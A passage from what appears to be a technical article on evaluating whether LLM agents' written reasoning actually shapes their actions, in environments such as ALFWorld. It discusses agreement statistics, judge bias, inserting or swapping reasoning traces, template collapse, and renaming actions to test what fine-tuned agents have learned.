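The cells also help in judging whether a gap could be due to chance. McNemar's test uses only the decisions where exactly one of the two actions is right, and calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as the observed one would be if each action were equally likely to be the right one. In the table, the split is 15 to 5 early and 12 to 2 late. The gap is the same, but the probability is about 4% in the first case and 1% in the second. The test assumes that decisions are independent, and steps from the same episode usually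 aren't, so it would be safer to take one step per episode or to resample whole episodes to estimate the uncertainty.

### Some changes of action are just noise

A model usually picks each token partly at random, so it can issue different commands for the same prompt even if its reasoning has no influence. The evaluator can estimate this noise by sampling the prompt action twice. If the prompt action and the CoT action differ at 25% of steps, but two prompt actions differ at 15%, much of the apparent revision may be noise.

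Liu and colleagues measured how consistent the prompt action was over repeated attempts and found it more consistent at steps where it matched the CoT action. They suggest that a stable first choice is harder for reasoning to change. That could be right, but noise alone would produce the same pattern, since an action that varies between attempts will also tend to differ from the action the model takes after reasoning.

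Reasoning can also raise accuracy without changing the model's top answer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared immediate and reasoned answers to forecasting questions, with ten attempts per question in each mode. The immediate answer matched the most common answer after reasoning on 67% of the main test questions, and on 64% and 56% of two other sets. Reasoning concentrated probability on the leading answer for about two-thirds of questions.

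Something similar could happen in an agent. Suppose that, at some step, the agent takes the right action in 6 of 10 attempts without reasoning and in 9 of 10 with it. The gap is 30 percentage points, but the most common action is the same in both modes. Reasoning has made the agent more reliable at this step, but it hasn't replaced a bad plan with a good one. To tell these two effects apart, the evaluator needs several attempts per mode to check whether the most common action changes.

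The four cells also miss some revisions. If reasoning replaces one wrong action with another, the decision still falls in the "both wrong" cell. Splitting that cell by whether the two actions match would show how often reasoning changes the action without correcting it.

### Agreement tends to rise with accuracy

Liu and colleagues take the growing agreement between the two modes as a sign that the final action increasingly follows from the prompt, and that reasoning continues the decision more than it revises it. But some growth in agreement is expected as accuracy rises, because two modes that are both right must agree when only one action is right.

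At a prompt accuracy of 70% and a CoT accuracy of 80%, the prompt action is wrong on 30 of 100 decisions and the CoT action on 20. Even if the mistakes never coincide, they cover only 50 decisions, so both modes are right on at least the other 50. In general,

agreement ≥ prompt accuracy + CoT accuracy − 100%

At the earlier accuracies of 40% and 50%, the same formula gives a negative number, so agreement could be as low as zero. Agreement could therefore rise a lot during training even if the model's reasoning remained just as able to change a bad first choice.

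Agreement is more useful when measured only on decisions where the prompt action is wrong. If the agent sticks with its wrong first choice more often at later checkpoints, growing accuracy can't fully explain the rise in agreement, although the remaining mistakes may be harder.

The comparison with exam questions has the same problem. Agreement didn't rise during training on MATH, MedQA and GPQA, which Liu and colleagues attribute to these datasets' much shorter prompts. They report agreement but not accuracy with and without reasoning. If the immediate answers didn't improve much, we would have little reason to expect agreement to rise.

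Immediate answers might lag behind on MATH because a competition problem often needs several intermediate calculations, and a model that has to answer at once has nowhere to write them down. Choosing the next command in a kitchen seldom requires such calculations. Suppose a model gets 20% of MATH problems right immediately at both checkpoints, while its accuracy with reasoning rises from 60% to 80%. The two modes can't agree on questions where exactly one of them is right, so the highest possible agreement falls from 60% to 40%.

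Since exam questions also lack a history and a list of currently valid commands, the contrast can't show that prompt length is what matters.

A better test would vary the prompt length while keeping the task the same. An evaluator could pad the exam questions with irrelevant text until they are as long as an ALFWorld prompt, then repeat the training. If length is the cause, agreement should start to rise. The evaluator could also train ALFWorld agents with histories of different lengths, though a longer history also contains more information.

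### Acting at once is unfamiliar to the model

In the fine-tuning data, a reasoning trace always comes before the action. During reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues also subtract 0.1 from the reward for responses in the wrong format. This training gives the model little or no practice at writing an action directly after the prompt. When it does badly without reasoning, the cause may be the unfamiliar format rather than an inability to choose the right action.

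*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) gives an extreme example from tests of chat models on short questions. Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.5 scored 79% on a sentiment task with reasoning and 3% when it had to answer only "positive" or "negative". On maths problems, it scored 96% with reasoning and 2% without. The paper concludes that the model can't function without reasoning, and reports that trying three answer formats made no difference.

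That explanation is believable for the maths problems, but the sentiment score is much harder to explain this way. There are only two possible answers, so a model guessing at random should get about half of them right. A score of 3% means that the model either picked the wrong label almost every time or, more likely, didn't give a label that the scoring program could use. Some versions of the test evidently measure whether the model can follow the answer format.

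An agent could have a milder form of the same problem. Early in training, it might write malformed commands when the response starts with an action tag, and later write valid ones because it has learned the command format. Prompt accuracy would then rise even if the agent hadn't become any better at choosing actions. The evaluator should therefore report how many immediate responses contain a valid command, separately from how many contain the right one. It would also help to get the prompt action in a second way, such as by asking only for an action, as *Act First, Reason Later* did.

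Another solution is to score the valid commands instead of having the model write one. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, placed the opening action tag in the response and computed the probability of each command on ALFWorld's action list. Scaling these probabilities to add up to 1 gives the model's preferences among the valid commands, and malformed output no longer matters.

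Their result contrasts with the parallel improvement that Liu and colleagues found. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reason about an action and predict what the environment would return. They rewarded one version for predicting the true next observation, another for matching an observation from a different step, and a third by coin toss. When these models acted in ALFWorld with an action list, their single-attempt success rates were 37.3%, 34.6% and 30.4%, compared with 11.5% for the untrained model.

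Che and colleagues then compared the models at 710 shared decision points. To measure how similar two models' choices were, they took the smaller of the two probabilities for each action and added them up. If one model chooses two actions with probabilities of 70% and 30%, and another chooses them with 50% each, the overlap is 50% + 30% = 80%. Without reasoning, the models' choices were similar. After reasoning, the three trained models' choices became more like one another and less like the untrained model's.

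Here, training mainly affected the actions taken after reasoning, probably because it never rewarded the choice of an action. It shaped the reasoning and the predictions, while Liu and colleagues also trained directly on the actions. That would fit their view that training on action tokens strengthens the direct route, which they test by leaving out some of that training. But the two studies also differ in their models and measures, and overlap between choices doesn't show which choices are better.

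Che and colleagues also counted how often the reasoning text proposed one action and then dropped it for another. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, labelled 6.0% of steps as revisions for the untrained model and 11.7% for the one trained on true observations. The researchers reviewed 60 of the steps labelled as revisions and confirmed only 40. Even a correct label wouldn't establish revision by reasoning in the sense used here. For example, an agent whose prompt action is to open the fridge can write that it will open a drawer, then change its mind and open the fridge.

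A control that takes more compute is to train a second model that never reasons, so that it has practised acting at once. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) did this, changing only the system prompt in the training setup. On tasks where the reasoning had scored low on both causal importance and verifiability, final accuracy with and without reasoning differed by about 5 points on average, compared with about 18 points on the other tasks. For an agent, the equivalent would be to fine-tune a copy on GPT-5.4's runs with the reasoning deleted. If the copy did as well as the original, the tasks could be learned without written reasoning, though the original might still be using its reasoning.

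### Earlier reasoning can be part of the prompt

Some agents keep their old reasoning traces in the history, so an action taken without new reasoning may still depend on reasoning from a few steps earlier. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Think?*, measured this dependence using successful runs by Qwen3.5-9B in ScienceWorld and WebShop. They deleted all reasoning after a chosen step but left the actions and observations unchanged. At each later step, they had the model act four times without new reasoning and counted how often it gave the original action.

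Some traces supported only the next action, while others supported several. This makes sense if a trace contains a plan, because the agent can follow the plan for a while before it needs a new one. A small difference between the actions taken with and without reasoning at those later steps therefore doesn't show that the agent ignores its reasoning.

The problem shouldn't affect Liu and colleagues' ALFWorld results much, since their prompt lists past observations and actions but not past reasoning. For agents that do keep past reasoning in the prompt, the evaluator can ask for the prompt action twice, once with that reasoning and once without it. The difference between the two shows how much the agent still relies on its earlier reasoning.

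### Several actions may be good

The four-cell table assumed that each decision had one right action, but there are often several. An agent looking for an egg could reasonably check the fridge or a countertop first. If GPT-5.4 went to the fridge in the recorded run, checking the countertop counts as a mistake because it doesn't match the reference action.

Scoring actions by whether they match GPT-5.4's can inflate the gains from fine-tuning. A model trained on many of GPT-5.4's runs may learn that GPT-5.4 usually starts with the fridge. Its prompt actions and CoT actions will then both match the reference more often, even if starting with the fridge is no better than starting elsewhere. Some of the parallel rise on the validation set could come from learning such habits. Success rates over whole episodes avoid this problem because the game doesn't score the agent on where it looked first.

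Differences in wording are the easiest to handle. Cheng and colleagues counted two commands as the same if they were equivalent after being put into a standard form. When commands do different things, the evaluator needs to know which of them are good.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a 9-by-9 grid in which the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The grid has only 142 valid states, which is small enough for a planner to find every optimal move in each state. A move counts as right if it is one of these.

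They forced gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to choose a move at many points during its reasoning, which showed how its preferred move changed. Of the 682 changes they examined, 161 went from an optimal move to a suboptimal one. The planner shows that these were not switches between equally good moves, so reasoning sometimes makes the chosen move worse, and a single average gap would hide this.

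ALFWorld is too large for such a solution at every step, but an evaluator can approximate one. The evaluator replays an episode up to the step in question, takes the prompt action, and has the agent finish the task in its normal mode several times, then does the same with the CoT action. If the success rates are about equal, there is little reason to call either action wrong. This takes many more runs than matching a reference, so it makes sense to use it only for steps where the two actions differ.

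The rule about agreement also fails when steps have several good actions, because both modes can be right at every step and still choose different actions each time. The rule is best used only where the planner, or another check, finds a single good action.

### GPT-5.4 as the judge

Asking GPT-5.4 which action is better allows for several good actions, but the runs used for fine-tuning also came from GPT-5.4, so it may favour actions like its own. This bias would make both modes look better as the model learned to imitate GPT-5.4, but it wouldn't necessarily favour one mode over the other.

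The order of the two actions is a bigger worry for the gap. In the judging prompt that Liu and colleagues print, the CoT action is always candidate A and the prompt action is always candidate B. If GPT-5.4 tends to pick the first option, the CoT action has an unfair advantage.

Even a constant bias in the judge can make a real trend look flatter. Suppose the judge picks A, the CoT action, in 40% of cases regardless of quality and judges the rest correctly. If the CoT action's true win rate rose 20 points, from 60% to 80%, the reported rate would rise only 12 points, from 76% to 88%.

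The manual check makes a bias that large unlikely, unless the order also influenced the people who did it. With 100 examples, 93% agreement is compatible with a true rate of roughly 86% to 97%. That is good enough for a broad comparison, but the judge's errors could easily hide small changes between checkpoints. A simple improvement would be to show the judge each pair in both orders and keep only the verdicts that don't change.

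The win rate also depends on how identical actions are counted. In the invented table, suppose the judge always recognises the right action. Among decisions where exactly one action is right, the CoT action wins 15 of 20 early and 12 of 14 late, so its win rate rises from 75% to 86%. But as a share of all 100 decisions, its wins fall from 15% to 12%. Liu and colleagues don't say how they treated identical pairs, which makes a stable win rate harder to interpret.

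### Reasoning matters more at some steps than others

An average over all steps can hide the few where reasoning is essential. If reasoning adds 50 points of accuracy at one step in five and nothing elsewhere, the average gain is only 10 points. Such an agent depends heavily on reasoning to finish its tasks, even though most of its commands would be the same without it.

Research on saving computation gives some idea of how much the need for reasoning varies. Cheng and colleagues trained agents to skip reasoning where earlier reasoning was enough. Their agents succeeded about as often as agents trained with ordinary fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, while writing 80% fewer reasoning tokens in WebShop but only 32% fewer in ScienceWorld. *Think Fast and Slow* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to choose how deeply to reason at each step. Its average success rate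 across ALFWorld and ScienceWorld was 82.3%, 14 points higher than with GRPO, and it used 62% fewer tokens.

The ranking of environments by tokens saved differs between studies, however. *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026), which studied when to cut a model's thinking short, compared its methods at savings of 20–50% in ALFWorld and 50–80% in ScienceWorld, the ranges where thinking traded off against success. This suggests that its model, OLMo3, could do without much of its thinking in ScienceWorld, where the agents in Cheng and colleagues' study saved the least. The models and the length of their usual reasoning differed, so the percentage of tokens saved doesn't depend on the environment alone.

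Evaluators can learn more by breaking the four cells down by kind of step. One useful division separates steps where a simple rule, such as matching words between the goal and the action list, already gives the right action from steps where it doesn't. Reasoning has little to add where the rule works. Where the rule is wrong but the prompt actions are right, the agent must be using some other direct route, which may or may not be sound. Reasoning is most likely to be helping on steps where only the CoT actions are right.

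## Replace the reasoning and see whether the action changes

Even when an agent acts differently after reasoning, the content of its trace may not be the cause. The agent might do better because it is responding in the format it practised. Swapping in a different trace while keeping the same prompt shows whether the content matters.

### How to insert a conflicting trace

Liu and colleagues used *conflicting traces*, which come from other cases and support a different action. Their procedure has five steps:

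1. Take a prompt and the trace that the model wrote for it.
2. Replace the trace with a randomly chosen one that led to a different action.
3. Cut the inserted trace at one of several lengths.
4. Start the model's response with the cut trace, so that the model treats it as its own reasoning, and add the opening action tag so that it has to act at once.
5. Check whether the action matches the prompt action or the action that the inserted trace led to.

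In ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and BFCL, later checkpoints kept the prompt action more often. This happened with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and in both the Llama model and Qwen3. Liu and colleagues conclude that training ties the final action more closely to the prompt. They plot these results but don't tabulate them.

Agents also tended to keep the prompt action more often on out-of-domain tasks than on in-domain ones. Prompt actions were about equally consistent over repeated attempts in both settings, so greater confidence doesn't seem to be the reason. Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning about unfamiliar tasks is of lower quality and so is less likely to change the action. If that's right, the difference may come as much from the inserted traces as from how the agent uses them.

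They vary the length of the inserted trace by a "truncation ratio" but never define it. It is probably the share of the trace they keep, since they describe the trend as strongest for "shorter truncations", and a short fragment would leave the prompt action in place more often. On this reading, a ratio of 0.1 cuts a 60-word trace to 6 words, perhaps just "The microwave is open and empty", which may not conflict with anything. If the ratio is instead the share removed, a ratio of 0.1 leaves nearly the whole trace, and an agent that keeps its prompt action does so despite much stronger pressure to change it. A useful control would insert a fragment of the same length from the agent's own trace.

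An agent can also take an action that matches neither the prompt action nor the trace's action. Suppose an early checkpoint keeps the prompt action in 40 of 100 cases, follows the trace in 40 and does something else in 20. A later checkpoint keeps the prompt action in 60 and follows the trace in 40. Agreement with the prompt action has risen by 20 points, but the trace has as much influence as before. Evaluators should therefore report all three shares.

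In the grid world with the key and the door, Okcu and colleagues ran nearly the same test and found that reasoning traces strongly influenced the model's choices. They combined the prompt from one decision with the start of the reasoning from another, cut at about 10%, 50% or 90% of its length. They tested 396 mismatched pairs and 396 controls in which the prompt and reasoning agreed. At the 90% cut, the model's top choice matched the inserted reasoning in 68.9% of mismatched pairs and 98.5% of controls. The controls show that inserting text doesn't in itself disrupt the model's choices.

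Even at the shortest cut, the model gave the action from the inserted reasoning an average probability of about 60% or more, and the action from the original prompt no more than about 17%. So a short fragment of reasoning can strongly affect the action, at least in this environment. The result shows that an agent's action isn't always fixed by the prompt. It doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues, because they measured a change over training, while Okcu and colleagues tested a single model.

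### Models rely on reasoning less when they don't need it

Liu and colleagues credit the method to two earlier works. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) compares eleven ways of detecting reasoning that doesn't reflect how a model decided. In the more useful work here, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter chat model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut the model's reasoning short, added mistakes, reworded it, or replaced it with rows of dots. They always started from reasoning about the same question, so swapping reasoning at random between cases is a later variation.

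In one example, the model had to work out 24% of 30%. The researchers changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20% and let it continue. It calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%. Here the written reasoning clearly affected the answer.

How often this happened depended heavily on the task. The last column of this table shows roughly how often, on average, the answer changed when the researchers cut the reasoning short at different points.

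| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Answers changed by cutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 44% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 12% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% |

On LogiQA, reasoning barely changed overall accuracy, but cutting it short changed about a quarter of the answers. Little or no difference in performance with and without reasoning is therefore poor evidence that the trace has no influence.

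The model also relied on its reasoning least where it could already answer well without it. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, answers changed less often when the model was larger or the sums were easier. Lanham and colleagues suspect that a model relies less on reasoning when it can confidently predict the answer without it.

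This suggests another explanation for Liu and colleagues' result. Their agents' prompt actions improved throughout training, so replacing the reasoning should change later checkpoints' actions less often, even if training did not make them disregard reasoning in general. To check this, an evaluator could again compare two checkpoints only on decisions where both have the wrong prompt action.

### Ignoring a trace can be good judgement

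A random trace from another episode may make no sense in the current one. Suppose the agent is holding an egg at the microwave and the inserted trace contains a plan to take a soap bar from the bathroom sink. The kitchen has no soap bar, and the prompt tells the agent to choose from a list of valid commands, so the agent is right to ignore the trace.

Learning to avoid invalid commands could produce the whole trend. Suppose 60 of 100 inserted traces recommend a command that isn't valid in the current state. An early checkpoint follows half of all traces, valid or not, for a total of 50. A later checkpoint has learned never to give an invalid command but still follows half of the 40 valid traces, for a total of 20. The share of traces followed has fallen from 50% to 20%, although the later checkpoint is just as likely to follow a valid one.

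The problem is probably smaller in the grid world, where the agent has only a few kinds of move and most of them make sense in many places. That may partly explain why Okcu and colleagues found such a strong effect.

There is good evidence from maths that a model can resist a trace because it recognises the mistake. In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) gave models reasoning for a slightly altered version of each problem and measured how much their accuracy fell. On GSM8K word problems, ChatGPT's accuracy fell by 56 points and GPT-4's by 21. GPT-4 was more accurate when each model used its own reasoning (81% against 70%), and it often treated the altered steps as errors and continued with correct ones. A test that counted a smaller drop as a sign of worse reasoning would therefore rank GPT-4 below ChatGPT.

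At a minimum, the inserted trace should mention only objects that exist in the current episode and recommend a valid command. The results should also be split by whether the prompt action was right, because rejecting bad advice in favor of a right action is good, and the failure we are worried about is keeping a wrong action despite good advice.

### Three better tests at the same microwave

Inserting three kinds of text can show whether an agent is using good judgement or ignoring the reasoning. At step 8 of the egg task, the agent is holding egg 1 in front of an open, empty microwave. We assume for now that its prompt action, heating the egg, is correct.

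The evaluator inserts **a trace for the same state with one wrong step**: "The microwave is open and empty. The egg is still on countertop 2, so I need to fetch it first." The trace fits the kitchen and the command it leads to should be valid, but the claim about the egg is false. The agent's real trace contained the same mistake. The history shows that the agent took the egg two steps earlier, so a careful agent should still heat it.

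The false claim in the inserted trace has to be one the agent can check against its prompt. If the prompt keeps only the last two steps of history, it no longer includes what the agent saw in the fridge at the start, so following a false claim about the fridge doesn't show that the agent is careless.

Another model can write the wrong steps. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) includes a prompt for generating a single plausible but wrong next step in the style of the earlier ones. It also includes a prompt for generating a rewording that keeps all the information, which is a useful comparison. If the rewording changes the action about as often as the wrong step does, the error isn't what changes the action.

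Suppose the agent wrongly closes the microwave instead of heating the egg when it has to answer at once. The evaluator inserts a correct trace: "I'm holding egg 1 and the microwave is open and empty, so I should heat egg 1 with microwave 1." An agent that can use reasoning to correct itself should now heat the egg. This is the most important test because it measures the ability that people hope training will improve.

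But this trace names the command, so the agent only has to copy it. Lanham and colleagues noticed that their model nearly always stated its answer in the last steps of its reasoning, so they avoided rewording whole traces. The evaluator can insert the trace again, ending it before "so I should". If the agent heats the egg only when it sees the full version, it is copying a recommendation. If it also heats the egg after seeing the shorter version, stating the relevant facts was enough.

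The evaluator inserts **an irrelevant text of the same length**, made up of a few accurate sentences about the room with no plan or command. This text shouldn't change the action. If it does in 10% of cases, and inserting the wrong step changes the action in 25%, the content of the wrong step can explain only about 15 percentage points.

Rows of dots are a less suitable filler than ordinary sentences, which can match the length of the trace without repetition. Dots never helped the model that Lanham and colleagues tested, and they slightly lowered its accuracy on some tasks, possibly because it had seldom seen anything like them. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a single "..." instead, citing evidence that filler without repetition gives more reliable measurements, but this no longer matches the length of the trace.

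The tests are most informative together. The percentages in this table are invented.

| Test | Agent that ignores traces | Agent that follows any trace | Agent that checks traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a wrong step | 5% | 90% | 15% |
| Accepts a correct trace when its prompt action is wrong | 5% | 90% | 80% |
| Changes its action after irrelevant text | 5% | 5% | 5% |

A test with only bad traces would hardly distinguish an agent that ignores traces from one that checks them, so Liu and colleagues' later checkpoints could be becoming either kind of agent. Their result is evidence that training makes agents harder to mislead with reasoning from elsewhere, but we don't yet know whether it also makes them harder to correct.

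The evaluator also has to decide whether the agent may keep writing after the inserted text. Liu and colleagues force an action immediately. Lanham and colleagues let the model continue after a mistake, and *Project Ariadne* (2026) does the same for agents, replacing one step with a contradictory one and regenerating everything after it. If the agent at the microwave may keep writing, it might write that it already has the egg after all, and then heat it. Its action wouldn't change, but it would have corrected the mistake in its written reasoning.

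A related problem with deleting a step is that the model may write it again, as Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) note in *Thought Branches*. They recommend generating many continuations after each edit, because a single one is a poor guide to the edit's effect. For an agent, it makes sense both to force an action after the edit, which shows how far the inserted text has already moved the choice, and to let the agent continue, which shows whether it can recover.

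### Training can also make answers more sensitive to reasoning

In question answering, training on reasoning seems to have had the opposite effect from the one in Liu and colleagues' agents. Paul and colleagues compared ways of training T5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters. Their test starts with a question such as whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan. GPT-4 changes one detail, replacing Vulcan with Neptune, and writes reasoning for each version. The model then answers the original question twice, once with each piece of reasoning:

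indirect effect = accuracy with the original question's reasoning − accuracy with the altered question's reasoning

A large effect means the answers depend on the reasoning. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions like this one, the effect was 19.4 points after ordinary fine-tuning and 32.2 after fine-tuning with reasoning. On QuaRel, which asks about everyday cause and effect, the figures were 19.4 and 29.2. The two versions had similar accuracy in normal use on StrategyQA (63.1% and 65.1%), so the difference there probably isn't just a side effect of a better model.

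The paper's own method, FRODO, trains one model to write reasoning and another to answer from it. It raised the effect to 39.9 on StrategyQA and 31.2 on QuaRel. In part of its training, the answering model is given a question with misleading reasoning and rewarded for the wrong answer that follows from it. This is meant to stop the model from going straight from question to answer, but it also directly trains the model to do well on the sensitivity test. An agent that follows any reasoning it is given would do well on that test too.

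Paul and colleagues noticed that high sensitivity can also come from copying. In multiple-choice questions, the reasoning used for training often contained the answer, and the model fine-tuned with reasoning learned to copy it. Copying from the trace can be as much of a shortcut as reading the action off the prompt.

Liu and colleagues say this earlier work found greater sensitivity in both maths and question answering. The maths evidence is weaker because it comes from comparing existing models that differ in much more than whether their training included reasoning. On GSM8K, the effect was 31.2 points for Flan-T5, whose training included reasoning, only slightly more than the 27.5 points for LLaMA-2-7B, a base model without such training. The effect for GPT-3.5-Instruct was 62.6 points.

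The two groups' results are easy to reconcile because their tests differ. Paul and colleagues inserted reasoning about a nearly identical question and compared finished models, while Liu and colleagues inserted reasoning from a random case and compared checkpoints of one model. The question prompts are also short, but an agent's prompt may include a history and a list of valid commands to check the trace against. Running the test with nearly identical cases on the agents' checkpoints would show whether the results really disagree.

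### Check whether the trace depends on the situation

The link from situation to trace fails if an agent would write the same stock reasoning in any kitchen. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure *template collapse*. It is easy to miss because the wording of the traces can vary. An agent might have twenty ways to write that it will consider its options carefully and take the most promising step, and choose among them at random whatever the task.

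Developers often monitor reinforcement learning by measuring entropy, which is higher when the model's output is more varied. To see why this misses template collapse, let *X* be everything the agent reads and *Z* the trace it writes. The total variety of traces has two parts:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

H(Z | X) measures how much the traces Z vary for the same prompt X, and the usual entropy measures track this quantity. The mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much information a trace carries about which prompt it came from. In template collapse, H(Z | X) stays high while I(X; Z) falls towards zero.

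Nobody can calculate the mutual information of long texts exactly, so Wang and colleagues estimate it with a matching task. They take a batch of prompts and the traces the model wrote for them, and use the model to compute how probable each trace is after every prompt in the batch. If a trace is most probable after its own prompt, it counts as a correct match.

Suppose a trace about heating an egg has a log-probability of −40 after its own prompt, −65 after one about cooling a tomato and −70 after one about a soap bottle. It is matched correctly because it is most probable after its own prompt. A generic trace about considering the options might have a log-probability of about −30 after all three, so matching it would be guesswork. With 64 prompts, guessing would be right 1.56% of the time. Most of the training runs used batches of 8 prompts with 16 attempts each, where guessing would be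 right 12.5% of the time.

The experiments mainly used Qwen2.5-3B, on tasks that included WebShop, maths problems and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Without countermeasures, matching accuracy fell early in training, before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different settings, the best version of the estimate had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy measures. So the estimate is a better warning sign than entropy, but it leaves much of the variation in task success unexplained.

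Wang and colleagues trace the problem to tasks where every attempt earns about the same reward. As in the GRPO example, these attempts give little or no information about which one was better. But training usually includes other pressures, such as the penalty for drifting from the reference model, that act the same way whatever the prompt. When rewards hardly vary, these pressures dominate the update and can gradually reduce the differences between traces for different prompts.

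To test this explanation, they sorted Sokoban tasks at each step by how much the rewards varied, and trained four models, each on a different quarter. From the most varied rewards to the least, the estimate of mutual information fell from 0.95 to 0.93, 0.81 and 0.73. Success rates were 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0%. The last success rate is slightly higher than the one before it, although the paper describes both measures as falling steadily. If these estimates are matching accuracies, as in the paper's other comparisons of this kind, even the worst model's traces could be matched to their prompts far more often than chance. Their dependence on the prompt would then have weakened, but not come close to collapsing.

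Training mostly on tasks with varied rewards raised success on Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9% with PPO, an algorithm related to GRPO, and raised average success on four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5%. But with GRPO, it lowered success on FrozenLake, a navigation task, from 70.9% to 67.9%.

Traces that are easy to match to their prompts aren't necessarily useful. When Wang and colleagues selected training tasks by response length, matching accuracy was 91%, but success on Sokoban was only 16%. When they selected by reward variation, matching accuracy was 84% and success was 38%. A trace can identify its prompt just by repeating a word from it, such as "egg", even if the rest is a stock plan. The prompt also includes the agent's earlier reasoning, so a trace may match because it repeats phrases from a few steps back.

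### Change one fact and swap the traces

A harder version of the matching game would use prompts that differ in only one fact. If the egg is on countertop 1 in one prompt and on countertop 2 in the other, the word "egg" doesn't help tell their traces apart. The same pair can also test whether the action depends on the trace. The evaluator swaps the two traces, and neither should seem out of place because the two situations are almost the same.

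*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) ran this test on agents that move log files, some of which are locked. Each pair of prompts differed only in whether one file started out locked. When the file's lock status stayed the same afterwards, Qwen3-8B reasoned and then moved the unlocked file in 45 of 114 pairs, and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104. Neither model moved the file when it was locked, so the lock evidently affected what they did. Swapping the reasoning traces changed which files the agents moved.

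In another version, the file's lock status changed partway through, so the agents had to keep track of it. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B tended to act on the outdated status, moving the file in 17 pairs when it was locked and in only 4 when it was unlocked. Given reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 39 pairs. With the reasoning held fixed, changing the history affected whether it moved the file in at most two pairs. The reasoning strongly affected the action, which is risky because the agent followed it even when the prompt showed that the file was locked.

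Qwen3.5-9B behaved differently when the lock changed. Reasoning cut the number of pairs in which the model moved the locked file from 98 to 7, but swapping the traces changed little. The model moved the unlocked file in only 12 pairs with reasoning and 13 without, so both traces probably led it to leave the file alone in most cases. An evaluator who ran only the swap would have concluded that reasoning hardly mattered to this agent. Running the same prompts with no trace is an easy way to avoid that mistake.

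## Rename the actions and leave the task unchanged

Swapping traces shows whether the action depends on the reasoning. An evaluator can also change something in the prompt that shouldn't matter, such as the names of the commands. At step 8 of the egg task, the right command might change from "heat egg 1 with microwave 1" to "warm egg 1 with microwave 1". An agent that has learned what the command does should be able to use the new name, but one that has only learned to write "heat" at a microwave may not.

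In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues turn this idea into a general test called PIPE (Perturb Interface Protocol for Evaluation).

### How PIPE changes the names

PIPE puts a small program between the agent and the environment. The program replaces the original action names in the prompt and in later observations, and translates the agent's commands back before the environment executes them. The tasks, the scoring and the effects of each action stay the same. If the agent uses an old name, it gets an error message.

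One set of new names consists of synonyms, and the other of meaningless symbols. In ALFWorld, "go to" becomes "navigate to" or "z1", and "heat" becomes "warm" or "z7". Several reviewers checked that the synonyms neither changed the meaning nor made the task easier or harder. The prompt still describes what each action does, so the agent should be able to work out which one it needs.

The result is a change in score:

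Δ = (score with synonyms + score with symbols) / 2 − score with original names

The paper's tables use this formula, so a negative Δ means the agent did worse with new names. The method section subtracts in the opposite order, so the same drop is positive there.

Gu and colleagues tested 16 environments, six from the AgentBench collection and ten from the AgentGym collection. (ALFWorld and WebShop are in both.) For AgentBench, they used models that other groups had already fine-tuned on recorded runs, mainly the AgentLM family, which is based on Meta's Llama 2. For AgentGym, they fine-tuned two Gemma3 and two Qwen3 models themselves and tested each before and after.

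The largest drops were in AgentBench's version of WebShop, which has only two actions, "search" and "click". AgentLM-14B scored 61.2 with the original names, 4.44 with synonyms and 3.08 with symbols, an average change (Δ) of −57.44. (This is presumably the model the paper elsewhere calls AgentLM-13B, since Llama 2 has a 13B version but no 14B one.) Agent-FLAN, whose training was meant to separate reasoning from following a format, fell from 46.1 to 13.6 with synonyms and 0 with symbols.

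Another group has since found the same weakness. In *One Task, Many Interfaces*, Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) renamed the two actions to "find" and "press", and AgentLM-7B's score fell from 78.9 to 5.5. After further training with neutral names, the model scored 76.0 with "find" and "press", so the synonyms didn't make the task impossible.

We can't tell whether the original fine-tuning caused the whole drop, because neither group reports how Llama 2 did before it. A model can have trouble with new names even without such fine-tuning. GPT-5-mini, which Gu and colleagues class as untrained, scored 36.2 in the same shop with the original names, 34.2 with synonyms and 1.25 with symbols.

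### Compare the drop before and after training

The obvious control is to run the renaming test on the same model before training, which the AgentGym experiments make possible. This table shows ALFWorld success rates in percent before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 7.5 → 30.5 | 7 → 10.5 | 5 → 4.5 |
| Gemma3-12B | 22.5 → 46 | 25 → 31.5 | 27 → 13 |
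| Qwen3-8B | 46 → 51 | 47 → 36.5 | 52 → 37.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 50.5 → 55 | 49 → 44 | 45 → 36 |

Before training, Gemma3-12B did slightly better with symbols than with the original names, by 4.5 points. After training, it did 33 points worse. Training therefore added 37.5 points to the drop:

extra drop = drop after training − drop before training = 33 − (−4.5) = 37.5

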